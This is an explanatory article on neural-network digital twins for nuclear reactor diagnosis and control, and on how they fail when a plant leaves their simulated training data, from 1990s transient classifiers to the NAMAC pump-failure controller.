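# Learned digital twins for safety-critical plant control, and what happens when the plant leaves their simulated training data

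## Learned twins and the ways a plant departs from their data

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a jet engine or a power station, that updates its state to match measurements taken while the system runs. The definition on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) web page *Digital Twins* requires synchronisation "at a frequency and fidelity sufficient to maintain state concurrence", meaning that the model must represent the plant as it is now. The twin sends back diagnoses, recommendations or control signals.

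A learned twin does this with a model trained on data, usually a neural network, instead of physics equations. Such a model can be accurate to a degree or two for plant states like those in its training data and badly wrong for others, and its output looks the same either way. *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2023) calls a state covered if the trained network can predict well there and uncovered if it cannot. For nuclear reactors, the training data come mainly from simulation, so a real plant can end up in an uncovered state in many ways.

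### Why a network stands in for the simulator

Serious reactor accidents are rare, and nobody can stage one to collect data. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* that advanced reactor designs have no operating history. Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting*, work with an electrically heated laboratory facility that runs near atmospheric pressure, but they still want synthetic data for scenarios they cannot safely reproduce on it.

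Engineers therefore rely on system codes, physics-based programs that simulate the whole plant. A system code divides the pipes, pumps and vessels into a chain of small volumes and solves for the mass, momentum and energy that pass between them at each time step. RELAP5, which the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory developed for the NRC, treats the flow as one-dimensional and represents each volume by its average conditions. The RELAP5 model of a test loop in *From Models To Experiments* (2025) has 122 volumes, each 100 mm long. Other system codes include SAM and GOTHIC and, for severe accidents, MELCOR and MAAP.

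These codes need much less computation than detailed fluid dynamics but can still be too slow for a control room. In *An Invariant Neural-Network Eddy-Viscosity Closure with Iterative Solver Coupling* (2026), SAM needed 6.3 minutes on one processor core to simulate a 120-second transient (a change of plant state over time) in a molten salt reactor, while the fluid-dynamics code Nek5000 needed 10.3 hours on 32 cores. In *A differentiable PCA-GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (2026), another system-level program took 6 to 15 minutes to simulate a single transient of a liquid-metal loop. Speed depends on the code and on how finely the engineer divides the plant, and a coarse model may well run faster than real time. But choosing an action means comparing several possible futures, and at 6.3 minutes a run, fifty candidate actions would occupy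 one core for more than five hours. Simulations of severe accidents routinely cover hours to days of plant time, according to *A Numerical Method for Coupling Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks and FDM* (2026). *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) states that operator support and learned automatic control both need predictions far faster than a system-code run.

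Engineers get round this by doing the slow work in advance. They run the system code hundreds or thousands of times with different starting conditions, faults and control actions, and store the results as training data. They then adjust a network's weights until its outputs match the stored ones. Almukhametov and colleagues generated 700 SAM runs of their three-loop facility, varying heater power, flow rates and initial wall temperatures. Their trained network forecast 300 seconds of behaviour in 2.86 seconds, about 105 times faster than real time. At the points without sensors, the average error was 0.91 K after 60 seconds and 2.18 K after 300. But they measured those errors against further SAM runs, which share every assumption of the training runs, so the figures measure only how well the network copies SAM.

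### Diagnosis, prognosis and the system that trips the reactor

Lin and colleagues, who built the NAMAC reactor controller from simulated pump failures, distinguish between diagnosis and prognosis twins. A diagnosis twin uses sensor readings to infer a quantity that no sensor measures. Theirs estimated the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from three sodium temperatures. A prognosis twin forecasts what the plant will do after a proposed control action. Theirs forecast the highest fuel temperature over a 200-second transient if the second pump sped up by a given amount. The forecast starts from a plant state that includes the diagnosed temperature, so an error in diagnosis gives it the wrong starting point.

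The harm caused by an error in a twin's output depends partly on whether a person or an algorithm acts on it. With an advisory twin, a person decides what to do. The twin in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) runs about 600 times faster than real time, so operators can compare control scenarios before choosing one. In one demonstration it estimated the heating power at 5,332 W when the true value was 5,000 W. An operator can compare such an estimate with other instruments before acting. Under direct control, an algorithm uses the forecast to move the pumps or valves, so it acts on any error before a person has checked the forecast.

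The reactor protection system is separate from both arrangements. It needs no forecast, because it compares measured quantities such as neutron power, coolant pressure and coolant flow with limits that analysts set beforehand. A common design has four independent channels, and when any two of them register a value beyond the limit, the system triggers a SCRAM, the rapid shutdown of the reactor. In a pressurised water reactor, the trip cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core under gravity. The supervisory designs that Almukhametov and colleagues have in mind keep protection separate from economic optimisation, and while that separation holds, a wrong twin is more likely to cause an unplanned shutdown than to damage fuel. The protection system is a strong backstop, but its limits depend on a safety analysis that makes its own assumptions.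 Lin and colleagues also mention remotely operated microreactors as a case where a system like theirs might replace the traditional control guidelines, and fewer people there would be able to check the twin's output before it affected the plant.

### Four kinds of departure

A twin computes an output y from inputs x. The plant can produce an out-of-distribution x, which is unlike anything in the training database in its values or in how they are combined. It can also produce a familiar x that now corresponds to a different y. A monitor that examines only the inputs may detect the first kind of change but cannot detect the second.

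The clearest departure is a scenario that nobody simulated. The database behind NAMAC contained one accident, in which one of two sodium pumps slows down and the other speeds up to compensate, and no coolant leaks. A leak would probably push temperatures and flows into patterns that no pump failure produces, but this would be detectable from the twin's inputs only if they included a measurement that the leak disturbed. If debris blocked a single fuel channel, the fuel there could overheat while the bulk sodium temperatures hardly moved, and a twin fed only those temperatures would receive ordinary inputs.

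A familiar scenario can also occur at an unfamiliar severity. In the NAMAC database, the failing pump always slowed to half speed in 50 seconds, and Lin and colleagues tried other coast-down rates to see how their system behaved outside its training data. This kind of departure usually shows in the inputs eventually, because some reading leaves the simulated range, but it may show later than one would like. A pump slowing to a standstill first passes through the same speeds as one slowing to half speed, so a twin that takes one snapshot at a time may have little information to distinguish the two. Rates of change or a short history of readings give it more information.

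The third possibility is that the scenario is familiar but the simulator is wrong about it. The simulator-plant gap is the difference between what the system code predicts and what the real plant does under the same conditions. Almukhametov and colleagues found such a gap on their own rig. At high power, the SAM predictions and the measurements drifted apart because water in the real heating chamber mixes in three dimensions and the real pipes lose heat in ways that the one-dimensional model does not capture. If a code misjudges only the link between the measured temperatures and an unmeasured one, the inputs look normal and inspecting them cannot reveal the gap. If it also misjudges the measured temperatures, real readings fall into combinations that the simulations never produced, so the inputs reveal part of the gap.

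The hidden part can be detected only once the outcome is known. A discrepancy checker, which compares the twin's forecast with what the plant then does, can detect it in a prognosis twin. This check doesn't work for a diagnosis twin, because no sensor measures the quantity it estimates. A trial also can't reveal a gap between the training data and the plant if the same code simulates both. Lin and colleagues deliberately used GOTHIC both to generate the training data and to act as the plant, to isolate the networks' errors.

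Finally, the plant may change after training, or a sensor may fail. Deposits build up in a heat exchanger, or a new pump responds slightly differently. A dead sensor is usually easy to detect because its value is missing or absurd. With a drifting sensor or a fouled heat exchanger, each reading is plausible, and the problem shows only in how the readings disagree. Wear that affects only an unmeasured quantity does not change the twin's inputs. Telling plant changes from sensor failures matters for control because a low flow reading may mean a failing pump, which calls for less power, or a failing flowmeter, which calls for a repair. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory, *Digital Twins for Health Monitoring to Support Advanced Control* (2025), list distinguishing component faults from sensor faults among the abilities a diagnostic system should have.

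### Straight lines and curved physics

When the inputs leave the simulated range, the network's output still follows from the function it learned in training. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The graph of each unit is a straight line with one kink, so the graph of the whole network is made of flat pieces joined at kinks. Training places the kinks so that the pieces fit the data. Beyond the data, training does not require any further kinks, and the last flat piece continues.

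*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under idealised training, the predictions of a very wide two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction from the origin of the input space. The slope settles at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments that also covered deeper and narrower networks, the predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, and a linear fit to them always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect line. Outside that range, the networks could not follow quadratic, cosine or square-root functions, but they could follow linear ones, provided that the training data extended in every direction.

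Much of plant physics is nonlinear. For example, the heat that coolant carries out of a reactor core equals the coolant's mass flow times its heat capacity times its temperature rise, so at constant power and heat capacity the rise is inversely proportional to flow. In an illustrative case, the rise is 100 °C at full flow, and a model trained on flows between 60% and 100% fits perfectly in that range. Below 60%, the model extrapolates in a straight line, using its slope at 60%.

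| Flow | True temperature rise | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 167 °C | 167 °C | 0 °C |
| 50% | 200 °C | 194 °C | 6 °C |
| 40% | 250 °C | 222 °C | 28 °C |
| 30% | 333 °C | 250 °C | 83 °C |
| 20% | 500 °C | 278 °C | 222 °C |

If f is the flow as a fraction of full flow, the shortfall is (100/f) × (1 − f/0.6)² degrees. It is tiny just outside the data and then grows fast. It always has the same sign, because the true curve bends upwards and so lies above its tangent at the edge of the data. If the plant's limit were a rise of 300 °C, the model at 30% flow would predict a margin of 50 °C when the coolant was 33 °C over the limit. This is a false positive, the dangerous kind of error, in which the twin's user accepts a wrong prediction as reliable or judges an unsafe state safe.

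Unlike in this example, a real reactor's power would respond to the rising temperature, and a low-flow trip would very likely act well before 30%. A trained network's slope at the edge of its data also need not match the true slope, so the error could be larger or smaller. Switching to tanh units, another common choice, would not fix the prediction, because their outputs are bounded and a network built from them eventually levels off. If it stayed at 167 °C, the error at 30% flow would double. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, tanh networks extrapolated well only when the target was itself a tanh function. Feeding the model 1/flow instead of flow would turn the curve into a straight line and remove the difficulty, but an engineer would need to know the right formula beforehand, which is easy for one heated channel and much harder for a whole plant. The problem extends beyond coolant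 flow. In *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, a review of machine learning across that field, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) conclude that the models' ability to generalise still needs strengthening.

### Two uncertainties, and the trouble with range checks

A twin could in principle attach a warning to each prediction by estimating its own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the training data, such as the ±1 °C of a typical thermocouple. More readings from the same instrument will not remove it, though a better instrument may reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Many different networks can fit the same training set, and their predictions tend to differ more where data are missing. In practice, one estimates it by training M networks from different random starting points (ten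 can be enough) and taking the variance of their predictions, (1/M) Σ μₘ(x)² − μ̄(x)², where μₘ is the prediction of network m and μ̄ is the average of all M predictions.

Epistemic uncertainty is the natural signal for a state the training data doesn't cover, but it can miss a gap between the simulator and the plant. If every network in the group learned from the same mistaken simulation, they can all agree on the same wrong answer, so the gap may not widen the spread of their predictions. Some uncertainty bands don't measure epistemic uncertainty. Almukhametov and colleagues, for example, draw bands from 64 parallel forecasts, which they make by feeding one network slightly different inputs, in line with the known errors of the instruments. These bands show how measurement error spreads through the forecast, and they could be narrow even in a region where the network has never had any data.

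A simpler precaution is to check that each input lies between its lowest and highest values in the training database. This would catch the 30% flow in the example above, but it misses many other departures because it checks the inputs one at a time. Suppose the database covers every combination of 60–100% power and 60–100% flow. With the same illustrative numbers, the temperature rise is 100 °C times power divided by flow, so it ranges from 60 °C to 167 °C. If the sensors then report full power, full flow and a rise of 160 °C, all three values are within their ranges, but the heat balance gives a rise of only 100 °C. Either a sensor has failed or the plant has changed. The three ranges define a solid box, and the states that obey the heat balance form a thin curved sheet inside it, so almost every point in the box violates the heat balance. Each further sensor adds another dimension to the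 box, and often another physical relation that the check ignores.

Other combinations are possible but absent from the data. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A network trained on data with such gaps, they note, may extrapolate incorrectly even when the target is linear. A reactor database can easily have the same defect. If the simulated operators always lower power and flow together, the database holds 60% flow only alongside 60% power. Full power at 60% flow, as in the first moments of a pump failure, still passes the range checks on both variables. Coverage detectors, which measure whether a twin's training data cover the plant's present state, have to account for such gaps.

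## 1990 to 2010: neural networks that could answer "don't know"

Nuclear engineers were training neural networks on simulated accidents decades before the term "digital twin" reached reactors. Unlike a twin, the early networks were built only to identify the accident in progress. When a pipe breaks or a pump stops, dozens of readings change at once, and operators have to work out the cause before they can choose a response. Bartlett (1990), in *Nuclear power plant status diagnostics using simulated condensation*, trained a network on 27 plant variables to recognise seven accidents and normal full-power operation. Bartlett and Uhrig (1992), in *Nuclear Power Plant Status Diagnostics Using an Artificial Neural Network*, used accidents from an operator-training simulator, including large coolant leaks, the ejection of a control rod and a leaking steam generator tube. They reported good results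 and recommended further work.

A network of this kind labels an event as one of the accidents in its training database, so it will probably mislabel an accident that is not in the database. An operator who believed the wrong label could follow the wrong procedure.

Building a complete database was unrealistic. Bartlett, Danofsky and colleagues (1993), in *Neural Network Recognition of Nuclear Power Plant Transients*, planned an adviser for Duane Arnold, a boiling-water reactor in Iowa, and drew up a first list of 85 transients with the plant's staff. They simulated many of them more than once, because the same fault looks different at another power level, at another severity or alongside a second malfunction. Simulating all 85 at three power levels and three severities would already take 765 runs. After the first year, their adviser could diagnose 23 distinct transients, using data from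 41 simulated scenarios.

### Distance from the stored examples

Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995), in *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that a classifier for a nuclear plant should answer "don't know" when a transient lies outside its accumulated knowledge. An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ*, has the subtitle "some networks don't know that they don't know". To give that answer, a classifier must measure how close the new data are to its training set. The multilayer perceptron, the most popular network of the time, has no such measure. It divides the space of possible readings into regions, one for each accident, and the boundaries between them extend beyond the training data. A state far from every training example therefore still falls into some region, often deep inside it,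 where the network's output looks most certain.

Their alternative was a probabilistic neural network, which keeps its training examples and compares each new set of readings with them. In the standard form, it converts the distance d between the new readings and each stored example into a score, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is a width the designer chooses. A stored example at a distance of σ scores 0.61, one at 3σ scores 0.011, and one at 5σ less than 0.000004. The network then averages the scores for each type of accident and picks the type with the highest average. To allow a "don't know" answer, the designer sets a minimum, and the network names an accident only if the highest average exceeds it.

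The minimum has to apply to the raw score. Suppose the new readings lie 5σ from the only stored pipe break and 6σ from the only stored pump trip. Both scores are negligible, but the first is about 245 times the second. If the designer rescales the scores to add up to 100%, the network gives a pipe break a probability of 99.6%, although the readings resemble neither accident.

Bartal and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulator data for San Onofre Unit 1, a 436-megawatt pressurised water reactor in California. They combined successive classifications of a developing transient to make the answer more accurate and consistent. They point out that the distance can also help explain a diagnosis, since an operator can look at the past cases most similar to the present one.

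This method's performance depends heavily on σ and the minimum score. A small σ makes the network reject familiar accidents that are slightly more severe than the stored ones, while a large σ makes it accept accidents it has never encountered. A designer can tune both numbers by holding back whole accident types and checking that the network rejects them, but only with accidents somebody has thought of.

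Distance also dilutes a departure that affects only one sensor. Suppose a plant has 33 readings, scaled to comparable units, and each normally differs from the nearest stored example by 0.3. The total distance is 0.3 × √33, or 1.72. If one reading then differs by 1.0, more than three times the usual amount, the total rises only to 1.97. That increase could easily pass as ordinary variation, even if that reading were the one that mattered. Nine years after Bartal and colleagues' paper, *Hybrid identification of nuclear power plant transients with artificial neural networks* (Embrechts and Benedek, 2004) still described "don't know" transients as especially challenging, though it reported that its own hybrid network classified them correctly.

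### A second network to predict the first one's error

Kim, Aljundi and Bartlett (1992), in *Nuclear Power Plant Fault-Diagnosis Using Artificial Neural Networks*, kept the perceptron and trained a second network to estimate its error. They used ten transients from the San Onofre training simulator. The first network took a snapshot of 33 plant variables and produced a four-digit binary code for the transient. They first trained it on two snapshots from each transient, one at the start and one when the transient was well established. They then ran it on all the data, added the snapshots with the largest errors to the training set and trained it again. The final training set had 113 snapshots.

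To get examples of the network's errors, they removed one snapshot, trained the network on the other 112 and applied it to the one left out. They recorded the error and the vector from that snapshot to its nearest neighbour among the rest. They repeated this for every snapshot to build a training set for the second network, which had 66 inputs: the 33 readings and the 33 components of the vector. Its output was the expected error of the diagnosis. They accepted a diagnosis once the predicted error fell below 0.1, a limit they call arbitrary.

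| Transient | Seconds to correct diagnosis | Further seconds until predicted error was below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine and reactor trip | 30 | 1 |
| Loss of main feedwater pumps | 3 | 0 |
| Closure of both main steam isolation valves | 28 | 0 |
| Trip of all reactor coolant pumps | 2 | 0 |
| Trip of one reactor coolant pump | 62 | 0 |
| Turbine trip from 50% power | 1 | never |
| Loss of coolant and off-site power | 14 | 0 |
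| Main steam line break | 4 | 31 |
| Stuck-open pressuriser safety valve, no high-pressure injection | immediate | 63 |
| Closure of one turbine governor valve | 16 | 0 |

The first network correctly identified the turbine trip from 50% power after one second, but the second network rejected the answer because its predicted error stayed above 0.1 throughout. Kim and colleagues explain that all the other transients started from full power, so the training set had little data near this one. The second network had therefore detected a real gap in the training data. For a safety system, rejecting a correct answer is better than accepting a wrong one.

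The trial did not test the more dangerous error, a wrong diagnosis with a low predicted error. All ten transients had contributed snapshots to the training set, and Kim and colleagues did not try an eleventh. The way they collected the errors also makes such errors likely. Each transient had about eleven snapshots, so removing one usually left others from the same transient in place. The second network therefore learned mostly about errors across small gaps in the data and, like the first, would be extrapolating when faced with a new kind of accident. Removing all of a transient's snapshots together would have been a harder and more relevant test.

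The method also took a lot of computation, because the first network had to be retrained 113 times. Kim (1994), in *Reliability assessment of nuclear power plant fault-diagnostic systems using artificial neural networks*, developed ways to split the data that needed less computation. Kim also developed a simpler scheme, "error estimation by series association", in which the second network receives the plant readings and the first network's answer. *Nuclear power plant fault diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation* (1996) applied this scheme to 33 simulated scenarios from Duane Arnold, covering 25 transients. The scheme estimated confidence more accurately than earlier ones, including in tests with different severities and added noise, and needed much less computation. Those tests still used variations on the same 25 transients. Kim also suggested treating a high predicted error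 as a sign that the first network needed more training data, which is close to how later coverage detectors would work.

### Estimating what a sensor should read

Both remedies depended on simulated accidents, so neither could reveal a gap between the simulator and the plant. A separate line of work learned instead from the plant's own records. The Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), from Argonne National Laboratory, learns from examples of normal operation how a plant's signals vary together. During operation, it estimates what each signal should be from all the latest readings. If the difference between the measured and estimated values (the residual) persists, the sensor may have drifted or some equipment may have changed. By 2005, nuclear plants were using MSET to monitor both sensors and equipment, according to *MSET Performance Optimization Through Regularization*.

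Commercial versions were proprietary, so the University of Tennessee team behind the third volume of NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2008) studied a similar method, auto-associative kernel regression. Its mathematics closely resembles that of the probabilistic network. If x is the vector of current readings and Xᵢ is a stored one, the method calculates:

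- the distance to each stored vector, dᵢ = ‖Xᵢ − x‖
- a weight for each stored vector, wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2h²), where h is a chosen width
- the estimate, x̂ = Σ wᵢXᵢ / Σ wᵢ
- the residual, r = x − x̂

For example, three sensors might measure the same water level, with a memory of three past states in which they all read 50, all read 52 and all read 54. With h = 1, current readings of 52, 52 and 53 give an estimate of 52.04 for each sensor. The first two residuals are −0.04 and the third is 0.96, so the third sensor has probably drifted.

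Suppose the level really falls to 40 and all three sensors measure it correctly. The closest stored state is 50, and it receives practically all the weight because the weights fall so steeply with distance. The estimate is therefore 50 and every residual is −10, as if three healthy sensors had failed together. A weighted average always stays within the range of the values it averages, so kernel regression levels off outside the data, whereas a ReLU network continues in a straight line. The raw weights sum to almost zero here, which would reveal the problem, but the estimate doesn't show it because the weights are divided by their sum.

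The Tennessee team tested kernel regression on records from an operating plant, using three pressuriser-level sensors and nine sensors for flow and pressure. They trained the model on 30,000 observations at high power, above 960 megawatts, and stored 500 of them as its memory. On later high-power data, the errors for the level sensors were between 0.04% and 0.10% of the sensors' span. On lower-power data, the errors, the uncertainty estimates and the smallest drift the model could detect all grew significantly. The review concludes that no nonlinear model can correctly extrapolate beyond its training region.

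One of the two uncertainty estimates in the NRC review could not have warned that the plant had left the training data, because it was a single average for the whole operating region, calculated before use by retraining the model many times on resampled data. The other came from a formula evaluated for each prediction, so it could increase when the plant moved away from the data. The review also recommends a separate reliability score, which should be zero if the readings leave the training range and otherwise depend on their similarity to the closest stored vector. This is much the same as Bartal and colleagues' "don't know" answer, with a range check added before it.

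Plant records remove the simulator-plant gap but have faults of their own. In another test, the team corrupted 30 of the 30,000 training observations with large outliers. For one level sensor, the resampling method then gave a 95% interval that contained only 26% of the later residuals. The formula's intervals contained the residuals but were two to ten times as wide as before. The review recommends inspecting the training data by eye, in addition to any automatic cleaning.

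The larger limitation is that the records contain almost no accidents. During a serious accident, a well-designed monitor of this kind would set its reliability score to zero and could no longer help operators judge which sensors to trust, just when they needed to know.

### What the NRC accepted in 2000

Sensor calibration was a good first use for these methods because the plant is in normal operation nearly all the time. Technicians traditionally recalibrated the safety instruments by hand at each refuelling, although fewer than 5% of the instruments needed correction, according to the first volume (2006) of the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*. In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, asked the NRC to approve a method for extending the time between calibrations. The NRC accepted the general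 concept of on-line monitoring in its safety evaluation of July 2000, but did not review or endorse the two algorithms in the proposal. It also listed 14 requirements that each plant had to address in its own application for a licence amendment.

Under the proposed scheme, technicians would still calibrate sensors manually, but less often. They would calibrate at least one sensor from each redundant group at every refuelling, so a group of four would take up to four refuellings, and no sensor could go more than eight years without calibration. They would also calibrate any sensor that the monitor found had drifted too far, regardless of the schedule. An undetected error in the model could therefore leave a bad sensor in service for up to eight years, though the plant would still have the other sensors in its group.

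The plant's narrow operating range was a problem even for this modest use. A monitor normally checks a sensor near full power, but a protection sensor has to be accurate at the limit that triggers a SCRAM, which the plant may rarely approach. The NRC review reports that a statistical study supported monitoring at a single operating point if the plant adds an allowance for the small chance that the sensor is out of calibration elsewhere in its range. The review also lists as an open challenge the assumption that the training data are free of errors and cover the plant's future operating range. Seasonal changes, repairs and new operating modes can break that assumption. In that case, the 2008 volume advises checking that the new data are free of faults, then retraining the model or adding the data to its memory.

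### Diagnosis without a forecast

By 2010, engineers had classifiers that could return "don't know" instead of an accident type, and monitors that could flag unfamiliar readings. Neither could forecast the result of a control action, as a prognosis twin must. Forecasting needs data that covers more plant states than diagnosis does. Checking the current readings is not enough, because the proposed action may take the plant from a state close to the stored examples to one the database doesn't cover.

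A "don't know" is also harder for an automatic controller to use than for an operator, because the controller still has to set a pump speed, and leaving the speed unchanged is itself a control action.

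## 2020: a reactor controller trained on simulated pump failures

NAMAC, the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system, combined a diagnosis with a forecast to choose a control action. North Carolina State University led the project, and ARPA-E, a US government energy research agency, funded it. According to the project's final report, *Development of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC) System*, it was meant to give operators recommendations while the plant runs. Lin (2022) gives two reasons for such a system in *Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors*, a set of slides about the project. Operators in existing control rooms work through thousands of pages of paper procedures, one procedure at a time, and designers of microreactors hope to rely less on human action.

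Lin and colleagues built the first version of NAMAC for a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that closed in 1994. Two pumps pushed liquid sodium through its core. They report severe galling in the seals and shafts of both pumps in 1963, when rubbing metal surfaces tore and stuck together, and minor binding in 1965 and 1970. Under the reactor's emergency procedure, if the flow dropped, operators were to try to restore normal conditions and, if that failed, insert the control rods and stop the pumps. NAMAC follows the same order. It looks for a speed for the second pump that would make up for the lost flow, and recommends a SCRAM (an emergency shutdown) if it finds none.

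### From three temperatures to a recommendation

The diagnosis twin first estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from three sodium temperatures, two from the plenums (collecting chambers) below the core and one from the plenum above it. It doesn't have to identify the type of accident, which was the main task of the 1990s networks, because the case study contains only one type.

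A routine called the strategy inventory then lists the possible actions. Each action specifies a target speed for the second pump and the fuel temperature at which the pump will start accelerating to it. The routine samples both values uniformly within the allowed limits. Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm finds good actions by trial and error, but judged their database too small to make its choices trustworthy.

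The prognosis twin forecasts the highest fuel temperature over a 200-second transient for each action in turn, using the diagnosed fuel temperature and its recent rate of change. The rate is calculated from two diagnosed temperatures, and the twin receives it for three different time intervals as a precaution.

The last step ranks the actions by safety margin. For action i, the margin is

Sᵢ = T_limit − T_max,i

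where T_max,i is the forecast peak and T_limit is the highest acceptable fuel temperature. NAMAC recommends the action with the largest margin. If no action has a positive margin, it recommends a SCRAM. Once the action is under way, a discrepancy checker compares the fuel temperature with the forecast.

Both twins are small feedforward networks with three layers of 20 units. The only history they receive is the rates of change, so the diagnosis twin treats each snapshot of the plant separately. Lin lists ReLU units for networks of this size. If the twins use them, their predictions would continue in roughly straight lines beyond the training data.

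### One pump failure, 1,024 responses

Lin and colleagues built the database by connecting GOTHIC to RAVEN, a program that selects input values, starts the simulations and collects the results. RAVEN selected 32 final speeds for the second pump and 32 trigger temperatures, and GOTHIC simulated all 1,024 combinations. Each simulated transient lasted 200 seconds and had a data point every 0.1 seconds, so the database held about two million snapshots, or 57 hours of plant time.

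Every transient started from the same steady state, and in every one the first pump slowed to half speed in 50 seconds. Two numbers describe such a failure, the pump's final speed and the time it takes to get there, and two more describe the second pump's response. Only the response varied across the database's 1,024 transients, so they all contained the same failure of the first pump.

The simulations all started from the same state and with the same failure, so they should have been identical until the second pump began to accelerate. Up to that moment, the fuel followed a single heating curve, with only one rate of rise at each temperature. In a faster failure, the fuel would pass through the same temperatures more quickly, and the database had no examples of this. The prognosis twin therefore probably had little chance to learn how faster heating should change its forecast.

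A larger database of the same kind would not have helped. Doubling the number of pump speeds and trigger temperatures would give 4,096 transients, but all of them would simulate the same pump failure. Lin and colleagues had defined a wider range of pump failures, but they trained the system on only one as a proof of concept and used others to test it outside its training data.

### The covered case

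For the main demonstration, Lin and colleagues used the same failure as in the database. Ten seconds after the first pump began to slow, NAMAC read the simulated sensors and recommended immediately raising the second pump to 150% of its normal speed. The limit for the fuel temperature was 685 °C, which Lin and colleagues chose using their own judgement.

| | Peak fuel temperature | Margin below 685 °C |
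|---|---|---|
| No action, simulated | 698.8 °C | −13.8 °C |
| Recommended action, forecast | 664.1 °C | 20.9 °C |
| Recommended action, simulated | 655.5 °C | 29.5 °C |

Without any action, the fuel temperature peaked well over the limit 53.5 seconds after the failure began. The recommended action kept it safely below the limit. The forecast was 8.6 °C too high, which is safer than being too low.

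This success is limited evidence of the forecast's value, because NAMAC chose the highest speed and the earliest start available. If more flow means cooler fuel and actions are ranked only by temperature, that choice will nearly always rank first, and an operator could have made it without a forecast. The ranking did not include pump wear, which might have favoured a gentler action. Lin and colleagues also found that changing the safety limit did not change the best action, which follows from the formula because the change shifts every margin by the same amount.

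The forecast matters more for deciding whether any action is good enough to avoid a SCRAM, which requires an error that is small compared with the margin. Lin and colleagues accepted a twin if its root mean square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, was below 5% of the predicted quantity, or about 30 °C. The forecast margin was only 20.9 °C. If the true peak had been 690 °C instead of 655.5 °C, the forecast of 664.1 °C would have been 25.9 °C too low. That error is within the accepted range, but NAMAC would have classified an unsafe action as safe.

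A twin could therefore pass the accuracy test and still give the wrong answer about safety. Because the test applies to an average, a twin that passed could also have individual errors above 30 °C. The 5% rule is somewhat arbitrary, because a percentage of a Celsius temperature depends on where zero is on the scale. For fuel at 606 °C, the normal peak temperature in Lin's slides, 5% is 30 degrees on the Celsius scale and 44 on the Kelvin scale. A better criterion would base the allowed error on the margin that the decision needs.

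On the training data, the errors were far smaller than the rule allowed, with a root mean square error of 1.42 °C for the diagnosis twin and 0.54 °C for the prognosis twin. In the demonstration, the diagnosis was wrong by up to 13 °C during the first ten seconds, and the forecast by 8.6 °C. These errors were about nine and sixteen times the training averages, even though the database covered the scenario, but individual errors can be larger than an average. One possible reason for the forecast's error is that the prognosis twin had to start from a diagnosed fuel temperature instead of the exact one from GOTHIC.

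### Faster and slower failures

Lin and colleagues then changed the rate at which the first pump slowed. The pump normally turned at about 100 radians per second, and in the database it slowed by 1 radian per second each second. The more severe tests used rates between 1 and 10, and at a rate of 10 the pump would lose half its speed in five seconds. The milder tests used rates between 0.1 and 1. NAMAC had between 1 and 10 seconds to collect readings before making its recommendation.

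For each test, they compared NAMAC's forecast for its recommended action with what happened in GOTHIC. They counted both false positives and false negatives. A false negative was a case in which NAMAC predicted that the fuel would exceed the limit but it did not, an error that would lead to an unnecessary SCRAM.

NAMAC correctly classified every case covered by its training data. Outside that data, it was mostly right about the milder failures, with a small rate of false negatives. For the more severe failures, it had a significant false positive rate, meaning the share of unsafe outcomes it predicted to be safe. An operator who trusted those predictions would have sped up the second pump when the reactor needed to shut down. Lin and colleagues ran these tests with the discrepancy checker switched off, though they expected it to catch such cases.

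The twin's errors are in the direction one would expect from training on a single failure. Its forecasts tend towards the consequences of that failure, whatever the first pump actually does, so they are too optimistic about worse failures and too pessimistic about milder ones. The dangerous errors therefore occur in the most severe accidents.

*Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021) describes the covered cases in these tests differently. In the 2020 paper, the covered cases have the same rate of slowing as the database but different final speeds and durations. In the 2021 paper, the pump always loses 50% of its speed, and only the time of the recommendation varies. The 2021 paper also reports that decision errors grew considerably when the loss was larger or smaller than 50%.

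This difference affects how much the perfect score shows. If the first pump slowed at the same rate as in the database but continued down to 20% of its normal speed, the failure would be identical to the one in the database for the first 50 seconds. NAMAC makes its recommendation within ten seconds, so it would receive the same readings in both cases and give the same forecast, as any network would, although the fuel might later get much hotter in one of them. If the covered cases didn't include different final speeds, the score applies to a single failure. If they did, the score would mean only that the extra loss of flow never changed whether the outcome was safe.

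Tests of the separate twins suggest that the forecast was the weaker part. Lin and colleagues varied the target loss, the mean squared error at which training stops. Outside the training data, the diagnosis twin's error stayed within 30 °C when the target was 0.5 or more, but exceeded 30 °C when it was lower. Fitting the training data less closely therefore made the diagnosis twin extrapolate better, a typical sign that the closer fits were overfitted. The prognosis twin's error outside the training data exceeded 30 °C at every target they tried.

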